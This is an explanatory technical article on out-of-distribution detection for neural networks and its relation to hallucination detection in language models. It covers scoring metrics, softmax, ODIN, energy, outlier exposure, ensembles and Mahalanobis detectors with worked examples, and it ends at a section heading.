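# Out-of-distribution detection as a safety tool, and how it relates to hallucination detection

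## What out-of-distribution, hallucination and confident error mean

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a neural network has received an input unlike those it was trained on. Hallucination detection means recognising when a generative model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has produced a false statement. Engineers want both for much the same reason. A network returns an answer to nearly any input, so they need to know when to distrust it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term "OOD detection" to 2017 and gives self-driving cars as a typical use. If a car encounters a scene unlike any in its training and can't make a safe decision, it should raise an alert and hand control to a human. The word "hallucination" came from machine translation, where it first meant a translation unrelated to the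 source sentence, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025).

OOD detectors and hallucination detectors both compute a number from the network and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. But an OOD detector flags the input, while a hallucination detector flags the answer. Most of the difficulty in the subject arises because a model can answer a strange question correctly and an ordinary one incorrectly.

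### From an image to a label, and from a prompt to a word

Take an image classifier that knows three classes: cat, dog and horse. An image enters as a grid of numbers. Each layer of the network turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the list that comes out of the layer just before the end is the feature vector, $h$. The last layer multiplies the features by a matrix of learned weights, $u = Wh$, which gives one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

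$$p_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse become probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the classifier outputs "cat". The spread of these probabilities expresses label uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which of the model's known labels is right.

The formula divides all the probability among cat, dog and horse, whatever the picture shows. It depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −7, −9 and −10 give exactly the same probabilities as 3, 1 and 0. A picture with very low logits for every class can therefore be classified with as much confidence as a good photograph of a cat. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier that confidently misclassifies an airplane.

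A language model does the same thing with a much longer list of labels. Its labels are tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model's layers turn the prompt into one vector per token, and only the last vector is used to predict the next token (*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, 2026). The model multiplies that vector by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry, which gives one logit per entry, and then applies softmax. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) describes this as a linear map applied to an embedding of the context, which is the same operation as the final layer of a classifier. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) also presents classification and language modelling as two uses of the same output vectors.

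*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) works through a toy example with a six-word vocabulary. The logits are 0, −0.03, 0.21, 1.13, 1.305 and 0.525, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.086, 0.083, 0.106, 0.265, 0.316 and 0.145. The fifth word, "fox", is the most likely, but its probability is less than a third.

An image classifier answers once, but a language model adds its chosen token to the text and classifies again, hundreds of times for a few paragraphs. A photograph of a cat has one right label, whereas a true sentence may begin with any of several tokens, so a low probability for the chosen token may just mean that there were other good ways to say the same thing. A token's probability therefore doesn't measure how likely the finished claim is to be true. A language model's vocabulary also lets it answer "I don't know",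 which the classifier can't do.

### Inside and outside the distribution

Statisticians treat training examples as draws from a probability distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from that same distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of difference, covariate shift and semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change in appearance or style but the correct labels stay the same, as when the classifier was trained on photographs and receives pencil sketches of cats. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) describes this as a change in $p(x)$ but not in $p(y|x)$. Under semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes the model was not trained to recognize, as with the airplane.

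Most research on OOD detection aims to detect semantic shift. Designers usually want a classifier to handle covariate shift, because a sketch of a cat still belongs to one of the classifier's known classes. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions by also defining OOD detection as finding samples to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". A hospital, for instance, may want its software to reject any scan that differs from the training scans, even if the software might have read it correctly.

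Researchers also classify OOD inputs by how far they are from the training data. For text, *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) calls inputs far OOD if they come from another domain, and near OOD if they come from the same domain but belong to new classes. For images, *Raising the bar on the evaluation of out-of-distribution detection* describes near OOD inputs as perceptually similar to the training images but different in meaning. For a classifier trained on cats and dogs, a fox is near OOD and an airplane is far OOD.

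In practice, it can be hard to tell a new class from an old one. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a collection of documents in categories such as letter, form, budget and resume. It uses a separate test set for each kind of shift; the covariate-shift set holds 1,002 documents of the known categories from a different source. It also reports that some research groups had tested classifiers on the collection using receipts and business cards as OOD examples, although the "budget" category already contains receipts and the "resume" category already contains business cards. Those groups could not have known this, because the collection's makers had never published definitions of the categories. A detector that correctly accepted a receipt as in-distribution would have been marked wrong.

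An example can be new to a model without being out-of-distribution, though people often confuse the two. The examples in a test set are normally both unseen and in-distribution (ID). *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the case of a translation system that is trained on United Nations documents and then given new ones. Every sentence may be new, but the same process produced them.

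The same holds for questions of fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The question was ordinary. Some people's birthdays appear in text thousands of times, while many appear only once, in an obituary, or never. If names in training and names in use come from the same mixture, a name absent from the training text is still an ordinary draw from that distribution. A question about that person is an unfamiliar input, meaning one about something rare or absent in the training data, but it can still be in-distribution.

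### Which distribution did a web-trained model learn from?

All of this assumes that someone can describe the training distribution. That is feasible for a classifier trained on a single labelled dataset, but nearly impossible for a model trained on a large part of the web. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the scarcity of OOD research on language models mainly to the size of the training corpora, which makes it hard to define what a model has *not* trained on. *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing language models, adds that outsiders often have no access to the data at all. Researchers therefore treat material published after a model's announced cut-off date as OOD. This is only a rough substitute, because a question about last month's election is new to an older model but has the same form as many election questions in its training data. Material that is OOD for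 one model may also be in the training data of the next.

Kalai and colleagues' example of an OOD prompt is the question of whether a pound of lead is heavier than a pound of feathers, which they think may be rare in training text. But versions of that riddle are common on the web, and nobody can tell whether this one is out-of-distribution without checking the training corpus.

Researchers have changed the definition of OOD for CLIP, a model that learned to match web images with their captions. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, report that OOD now means outside the list of class names that the user supplies, regardless of CLIP's training data. A photograph of a horse is therefore OOD for a user who typed "cat, dog" and ID for a user who typed "cat, dog, horse", although the model is the same and its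 training data may have included many horses. The task is workable, but its results concern the user's list and reveal little about how CLIP behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise defining out-of-distribution (OOD) data simply as data from a different distribution. Taken strictly, that definition covers almost everything, since even next year's photographs will differ slightly in distribution from this year's. They distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the distribution of inputs a chatbot receives keeps changing, because the model's outputs influence its users, the users adapt their prompts, and fine-tuning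 changes the model again.

### Rival meanings of hallucination

In the older sense of the word, used in research on summarising, a hallucination is anything in a summary that the source document does not support, even if it happens to be true. In the newer and more common sense, a hallucination is a falsehood that sounds plausible. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and a later version of their work in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), uses the phrase "confident, plausible falsehoods". Some definitions include both meanings. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as fluent content that is either factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence.

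In simple cases, whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on the definition. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, defines hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the input. In one of its examples, a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games, but the model's training data ends in September 2023. The model answers "Tokyo, 2021", which is false but consistent with its training data, so it is not a hallucination under this definition. In another example, the user supplies a document stating that the 2024 games took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the input, even though the games did take place in Paris.

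*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) goes further in the same direction and counts any claim without support in the training data as a hallucination, even if the claim is correct. A lucky guess at a birthday is therefore a hallucination, but a popular myth repeated in the training text is not, because it has support there despite being false. Kalai and colleagues avoid this conflict between falsehood and lack of support by assuming in their proofs that the training data is error-free. No factual error can have support in such data, but real corpora contain plenty of errors.

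Liu and colleagues propose to make the choice explicit. An evaluator first names a reference world, which may be a document, a database or the real world, then states which part of it bears on the input and which source wins when two conflict. An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. In their test case, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but correct if it is the real world. Claims that nobody can evaluate are marked "unknown" and do not count as hallucinations, whereas the strict support definition does count additions that are neither supported nor refuted.

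A detector built for one definition of hallucination will score worse under another, so a claim such as "detects 80% of hallucinations" means little without knowing which definition was used. Unless a study gives a different definition, the sensible default is a plausible but false output of a generative model.

### Confidence, and whether it is earned

A confident error is a wrong output that scores high on the model's own confidence measure. In a classifier, this measure is often the largest softmax probability. In a language model, it may be the probability of the answer's tokens, the agreement among repeated answers, or a confidence percentage written in the model's output, and these measures can disagree.

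A model can word an answer confidently even when it gives that answer a low probability. DeepSeek-V3 stated "03-07" with no sign of doubt, but it gave three different dates in three attempts, which suggests that it gave no single date a high probability. By a measure based on repeated sampling, this error was probably unconfident, and a detector could have caught it. False answers that stay the same every time are harder to catch. Alansari and Luqman note that detectors based on uncertainty often miss hallucinations when the model shows high confidence in them.

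Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the predictions are right. Kalai and colleagues use the statistician Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which they announce a 70% chance of rain. The paper also reprints charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers.

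A well-calibrated model still makes confident errors. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a thousand answers at 95% confidence, about fifty of them are wrong. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence scores help pick out the wrong answers. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A detector has to rank cases, so evaluating it requires measures other than calibration.

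### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a detector gives each image a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for images that look in-distribution (ID). Whoever deploys it must choose a threshold. The system accepts images that score at or above the threshold and flags the rest. In selective prediction, a system answers only when a score passes the threshold, and otherwise abstains or hands over to a person.

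AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the share of ID-OOD image pairs that a detector ranks correctly, which here means giving the ID image the higher score. In a hypothetical example, eighteen of twenty ID images score between 0.80 and 0.99, one scores 0.60 and one scores 0.30. Five OOD images score 0.995, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20. The OOD image at 0.995 outscores all twenty ID images, so none of its pairs are ranked correctly. The other four have 18, 19, 19 and 20 correct pairs. That makes 76 correct pairs out of 100, so the AUROC is 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some papers report the same figure as 76.

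FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so a lower value is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", and accepting an OOD input counts as a false positive because ID is the positive class by convention. To accept nineteen of the twenty ID images, the threshold must be 0.60. Two of the five OOD images also pass it, so the FPR95 is 40%.

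AUROC can improve while FPR95 stays the same. If the worst OOD image's score drops from 0.995 to 0.75, the AUROC rises to 0.94, but the FPR95 stays at 40% because the detector still accepts the image as in-distribution.

Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of alarms that are false does. If 100 of every 10,000 images are OOD, a detector at this threshold flags 60 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so about nine in ten alarms are false.

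### Unusual inputs against wrong answers

Researchers grade hallucination detectors with the same calculation, but label examples "false" instead of "OOD". Failure detection is the broader task of flagging wrong predictions, whatever their cause. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) separates it from OOD detection and warns that very good OOD detection results can give a false impression of safety. An input can be in or out of distribution, and the model's prediction can be right or wrong, so there are four kinds of case.

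| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **ID input** | A chatbot gives Einstein's birthday correctly | A chatbot invents a birthday for a little-known researcher |
| **OOD input** | A learned formula gives the correct value far outside the region of its training inputs | A cat-dog classifier labels an airplane "dog" |

An OOD detector should flag the bottom row, and a failure detector should flag the right-hand column. The two agree about Einstein and the airplane. A perfect OOD detector would not flag the invented birthday, even though it is an error.

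The example for the remaining cell, OOD and right, comes from an experiment in *Exactness at Inference* (2026). The task was to learn a periodic function from inputs that covered only 0.61 of one period. Many queries lay far from those inputs, but because the function repeats, the training data determined the answer for 56.3% of them. A symbolic formula that a program had inferred from the data answered that 56.3% correctly to within about $10^{-16}$. A detector based on distance to the nearest training example still abstained on them. A group of six neural networks failed badly on the same queries, so whether an OOD input belongs under "right" or "wrong" depends on the model as well as the input.

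Research on image classifiers has tended to obscure the case where a model answers an out-of-distribution (OOD) input correctly. Under semantic shift, the true label is not among the labels the classifier can choose, so every answer it gives is wrong by construction. A model can get OOD inputs right when the test includes covariate shift, or when the model is a language model that can answer outside any fixed list.

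The 25 invented images show how differently the same scores can perform on the two tasks. Suppose the OOD images at 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20 are pencil sketches of cats and dogs that the classifier names correctly, and the other two OOD images are an airplane and a truck. Suppose also that the classifier gets one ID photograph wrong, the one at 0.60. There are then three errors, at 0.995, 0.60 and 0.50, and 22 right answers, which makes 66 pairs of one error and one right answer. The right answer has the higher score in 38 of them. The detector therefore has an AUROC of 0.58 for errors, compared with 0.76 for OOD inputs, on the same images and with the same scores.

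## Detectors that read a classifier's outputs

The simplest detectors need only the logits that a classifier already produces. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, scored each input by its maximum softmax probability, the largest of the class probabilities $p_k$:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) introduced the standard baseline for OOD detection, which scores each input by the classifier's highest softmax probability. They used the same score for failure detection. They expected it to work for both tasks because correct predictions on ordinary inputs tend to get higher probabilities than errors or OOD inputs do.

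The experiments covered images, text and speech. The image classifiers were trained to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or to sort small colour photographs into 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The text classifiers sorted film reviews by sentiment or newsgroup posts by subject, or labelled each word in newspaper text by part of speech.

| Trained on | AUROC for errors | AUROC for OOD inputs | OOD inputs |
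|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.97 | 0.91 | Letters, photographs, noise |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.96 | Photographs of scenes, noise |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.87 | 0.90 | Photographs of scenes, noise |
| Film reviews | 0.82 | 0.94 | Product reviews, professional film reviews |
| 15 newsgroups | 0.89 | 0.75 | 5 other newsgroups |
| Newspaper words | 0.96 | 0.80 and 0.61 | Tweets and blog posts |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and Hendrycks and Gimpel told later researchers not to compare against the exact values. But they already show that the score can perform differently at detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs. On newspaper text, it detected errors very well but barely detected blog posts as OOD, while on film reviews it detected OOD inputs better than errors. The paper also describes the ID examples in the OOD test in two ways, once as the correctly classified test examples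 and once as all test examples. Leaving out the misclassified examples makes the OOD test easier, because they tend to score low.

A high probability on its own means little. The digit classifier's average maximum probability was 91% on random noise, compared with 86% on real digits that it misread. The detector still reached an AUROC of 0.90 on the noise because ordinary digits usually scored even higher.

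In one speech experiment in the same paper, a network transcribed recordings, and background noise from places such as airports, trains and restaurants more than doubled its transcription errors. The softmax score separated noisy recordings from clean ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.98 to 1.00. In another experiment, a different network labelled short slices of speech, and noise from the same collection raised its error rate only from 29.69% to 30.43%. The AUROCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, and Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the weaker detection to the small loss of accuracy. Other differences between the two networks limit the comparison, but it suggests that the softmax score depends more on how hard an input is for the network than on where the input came from. This is useful for catching errors but a drawback for finding OOD inputs, and Li and colleagues call label uncertainty the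 wrong quantity for that task.

### Temperature and a nudge to the image

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the softmax score but made two changes before reading it. They called the method ODIN. The first change divides every logit $u_i$ by a number $T$, the temperature:

$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

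Training uses $T=1$, whereas ODIN may use $T=1000$. At that temperature all the probabilities are nearly equal, which sounds useless, but a detector needs only the order of the scores. For $N$ classes and a large $T$, the largest probability is approximately

$$S_{\max}(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{N - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i (u_{\max} - u_i)}$$

The score now depends on the average gap between the top logit and the others. At $T=1$ it depends mostly on the gap between the top two, because the exponential makes the contribution of much lower logits negligible. Liang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a dog. The network gives "dog" a high logit, "cat" a slightly lower one, and vehicles far lower ones. The resemblance between dogs and cats lowers the softmax score even though the photograph is ordinary.

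Suppose the dog photograph has logits of 6 for dog, 5 for cat and −2 for horse, and an airplane has logits of 3, 1 and 1. At $T=1$ their maximum probabilities are 0.731 and 0.787, so the airplane looks more familiar than the dog. At $T=1000$ they are 0.3343 and 0.3338, so the dog correctly scores higher, although these values are no longer meaningful as probabilities. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that researchers also use temperature to calibrate classifiers, but with a much milder value.

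ODIN's second change alters the image. It moves every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\max}(x;T)\big)$$

For small $\varepsilon$, the logarithm of the score rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for ID images, so the perturbation raises their scores more and widens the gap between ID and OOD scores.

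ODIN cut the FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped images from Tiny ImageNet as OOD inputs. But to get such figures, the researchers set aside 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and chose the $T$ and $\varepsilon$ that worked best on them. The designer of a real system rarely has samples of the OOD inputs it will receive, though Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images appeared not to matter much. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) modified the search for $\varepsilon$ so that it uses no OOD data.

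Near OOD inputs were harder to detect. Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes and used the remaining 20 as OOD inputs. ODIN lowered the network's FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1% on these inputs, compared with 72.9% to 22.7% on cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures.

### Scores that keep the size of the logits

Whatever the temperature, softmax still discards the overall size of the logits. Two later scores keep it.

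One detector uses the maximum logit, $\max_k u_k$, as its score. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of which look alike. A photograph of a terrier may resemble several breeds on the list, so softmax spreads the probability among them and the largest probability is low. The low probability makes the photograph look OOD, even though the classifier is only unsure of the breed. The maximum logit avoids this problem because it doesn't shrink when other logits are also high.

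On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap little, switching from softmax to the maximum logit raised the average AUROC only from 0.901 to 0.902. For a network trained on Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, the average rose from 0.76 to 0.86. About half of that gain came from a single set of computer-generated blobs, on which the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. On photographs of scene types missing from the training classes, it rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. For a network trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the switch lowered the AUROC on one kind of random noise from 0.89 to 0.79. The maximum logit has a practical advantage for classifiers that assign several labels to one image, since their outputs are not softmax probabilities.

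The other score is energy. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, defined it, at their recommended temperature of 1, as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{u_k}$$

Low energy counts as ID and high energy as OOD. The sum is the denominator of softmax, the very thing that softmax divides out. Three sets of logits show how the scores differ:

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Average gap below the top logit | Maximum logit | Energy |
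|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.936 | 3.5 | 4 | −4.07 |
| 8, 5, 4 | 0.936 | 3.5 | 8 | −8.07 |
| 4, 4, 0 | 0.495 | 2 | 4 | −4.70 |

The first two rows have identical probabilities, but their energies differ by 4. Liu and colleagues give a similar example from a real CIFAR-10 classifier. A CIFAR-10 photograph had a softmax score of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while a picture of a house number had a softmax score of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

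Energy and the maximum logit are close relatives. Rearranging the formulas gives

$$-E(x) = u_{\max} - \log p_{\max}$$

so the two nearly coincide whenever the classifier is confident. In the house-number example, the top logits must have been about 11.2 and 7.1, and would have separated the images just as well.

They differ when the classifier splits its probability evenly between two classes, as in the third row of the table. The energy there is *lower* than in the first row, which means more ID. An image that looks equally like a cat and a dog resembles two familiar classes, so this is sensible for OOD detection. But about half of the classifier's answers on such images will be wrong, and an energy detector would not flag them. So a change that improves one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's two tasks can harm the other.

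On CIFAR-10, energy reduced the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. The AUROC fell on two of the six, the pictures of textures and of house numbers. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 fell only from 80.4% to 73.6%. Energy is attractive because it needs no tuning or OOD examples, and in these tests it roughly matched ODIN, which needs both.

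Liu and colleagues also claim that energy is theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs, because training pushes energy down on the training data. This argument has a gap, because the usual training loss, $-\log p_y$ for the correct class $y$, depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding 4 to every logit of a training image changes its energy by 4 but leaves its loss unchanged, so training doesn't directly determine the energy. Trained networks do tend to have larger logits on familiar images, but the evidence for this is experimental.

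Some of that evidence suggests that the overall level of the logits matters less than the example with 4, 1, 0 and 8, 5, 4 implies. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the average logit is often similar for ID and OOD inputs, but that OOD inputs tend to have a lower top logit and higher logits for the other classes. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that detection got worse when they raised the temperature in the energy formula, because at a very high temperature energy reduces to the average logit plus a constant. LogitGap, the score that the 2025 paper proposes, is the average gap between the top logit and the rest, which is the quantity that ODIN isolates with a high temperature.

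*TriScore* (2026) still builds on the energy score, but first corrects a bias toward classes whose logits are systematically larger whatever the image contains. It subtracts each class's average logit on ID data and computes the energy from the result.

### Training on outliers

All of these scores take the classifier as it is. Outlier exposure changes the classifier, by training it to be unsure about a collection of images that belong to none of its classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned an existing classifier to minimise

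$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on labelled training data. The second is smallest when all $K$ classes get equal probability on an outlier $x'$. For three classes, that minimum is 1.10. If the classifier gives an outlier the probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the second term is 1.84, and training pushes the probabilities towards a third each. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. After fine-tuning, the detector is again the maximum softmax probability.

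For the CIFAR classifiers, the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web pictures. The researchers removed the CIFAR images from it and used different datasets for the test outliers. The average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100. In a test on newsgroup posts, it rose from 0.827 to 0.977. The training also helped with outliers very different from those the network had seen. For example, a house-number classifier whose training outliers were all natural photographs got better at flagging emojis.

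The choice of outliers matters a great deal. When Hendrycks and colleagues used training images with added noise as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Using CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier barely helped. Variety mattered more than quantity, and 50,000 of the web pictures worked almost as well as the full collection. For text, the outliers also had to resemble the training data somewhat, or the network could lower the loss by picking up on superficial differences.

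Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to energy. In place of the second term, they penalise ID images whose energy exceeds one limit, $m_{\text{in}}$, and outliers whose energy falls below another, $m_{\text{out}}$:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0, E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{out}}}\big[\max(0, m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big]$$

In a comparison on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 8.5% after ordinary outlier exposure and 3.3% after energy training. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 58.1% and 47.6%. Outlier exposure raised the CIFAR-10 error rate only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.32%.

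*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that a network that perfectly minimised the energy training loss would be equivalent, as a detector, to a binary classifier trained to tell the ID data from the outliers. With cats and dogs as the ID classes, such a detector learns what separates them from the particular outlier images used in training, rather than relying on the classifier's uncertainty between cat and dog. How well it works on other inputs therefore depends on those outlier images.

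### Ensembles and the two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The data may be noisy, as when a photograph is so blurred that people would disagree about whether it shows a cat or a dog. More training photographs wouldn't reduce this kind of uncertainty, which statisticians call aleatoric. Or the training data may be limited, as when the classifier was trained on few examples of a certain breed. More examples would reduce this kind, which is called epistemic. OOD detection is mainly concerned with epistemic uncertainty, but a single softmax output mixes the two.

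One way to separate them is to use an ensemble. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend training five networks on the same data, each from a different random start and with the examples in a different order, and averaging their probabilities. The networks should agree when the data determine the answer, but random differences in training should lead them to different answers when the data leave it open. The researchers reported higher uncertainty on OOD inputs, but the method requires training and running five networks.

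Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, write the split as an exact equation. They measure the uncertainty of any set of probabilities by $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. If $p^{(m)}$ is the output of network $m$ and $\bar{p}$ the average output, then

$$U(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\sum_k \text{Var}_m\big[p_k^{(m)}\big]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\text{average}_m\, U\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{average uncertainty of one network}}$$

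If two networks each give two classes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.5, all of it from the second term. If one network gives 1 and 0 while the other gives 0 and 1, the average probabilities and total uncertainty are the same, but all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. Researchers commonly interpret disagreement as uncertainty due to limited data and the second term as uncertainty due to noise, but the equation only describes what the networks output. Five networks that all label an airplane "dog" with 99% probability show almost no uncertainty of either kind, no matter how little they learned about airplanes.

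Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's networks adds information beyond a single network's uncertainty, using ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Disagreement was higher on OOD images than on ID ones, but the difference almost vanished when they compared images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain. Disagreement rose on shifted images because each network had become less certain by itself, which one network's output would have shown. They also found that a single larger network could match an ensemble's benefits. All their OOD datasets contained new or corrupted photographs of classes the networks were trained on, so the result concerns covariate shift and leaves open whether disagreement helps detect images of new classes.

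## Detectors that measure distance or density

A distance-based detector compares the input's feature vector with those of the training images and flags the input if none of them are similar. It doesn't use the classifier's label or confidence.

Distance-based detectors also avoid a weakness of softmax. As a feature vector moves away from the boundary between "cat" and "dog" on the dog side, the softmax probability of "dog" keeps rising, even far beyond the region where feature vectors of real dogs lie.

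### Mahalanobis distance

The best-known distance score comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It works on an existing classifier, without retraining. First, the designer runs the training images through the network and collects their feature vectors. The average vector of each class $c$ is its mean, $\mu_c$. A single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, records how widely features spread around their class means in each direction. For a new input with features $h$, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ is

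$$D_c(h) = (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

The detector takes the smallest of these distances and flags the input if it exceeds a threshold.

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training features vary little. For example, suppose a class has two uncorrelated features with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are $2^2/4 = 1$ and $2^2/0.25 = 16$. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is unremarkable, and the second is four standard deviations away.

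The formula suits features that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution within each class. Lee and colleagues point out that if every class also has the same covariance, the label probabilities have exactly the form of softmax. Other distributions lead to softmax too, so a softmax classifier's features need not be Gaussian. Lee and colleagues also assigned each test image to the class whose mean was nearest in Mahalanobis distance, and this matched the softmax classifier's accuracy. That result mainly shows that the class means separate the classes well, though *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* takes it as support for the Gaussian assumption. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test of normality on a classifier's features, and every class failed it.

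Lee and colleagues added two refinements. One nudges the pixels, as ODIN does, but in the direction that reduces the distance. The other computes distances at several layers and combines them in a weighted sum. With house numbers as OOD inputs for a CIFAR-10 classifier, they obtained these results:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 13.5% |
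| Mahalanobis, final features only | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis with nudged pixels | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| Mahalanobis with nudged pixels and several layers | 0.991 | 3.6% |

Plain distance beat softmax but lost to ODIN, so the lead over ODIN comes from the refinements. These need tuning, which the researchers did with 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset they tested on. They then repeated the tests after tuning on adversarial images instead, which are altered to fool the classifier. Some results barely changed, but for one network trained on CIFAR-100, the FPR95 on house numbers rose from 8.1% to 58.1%.

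### Subtracting what all classes share

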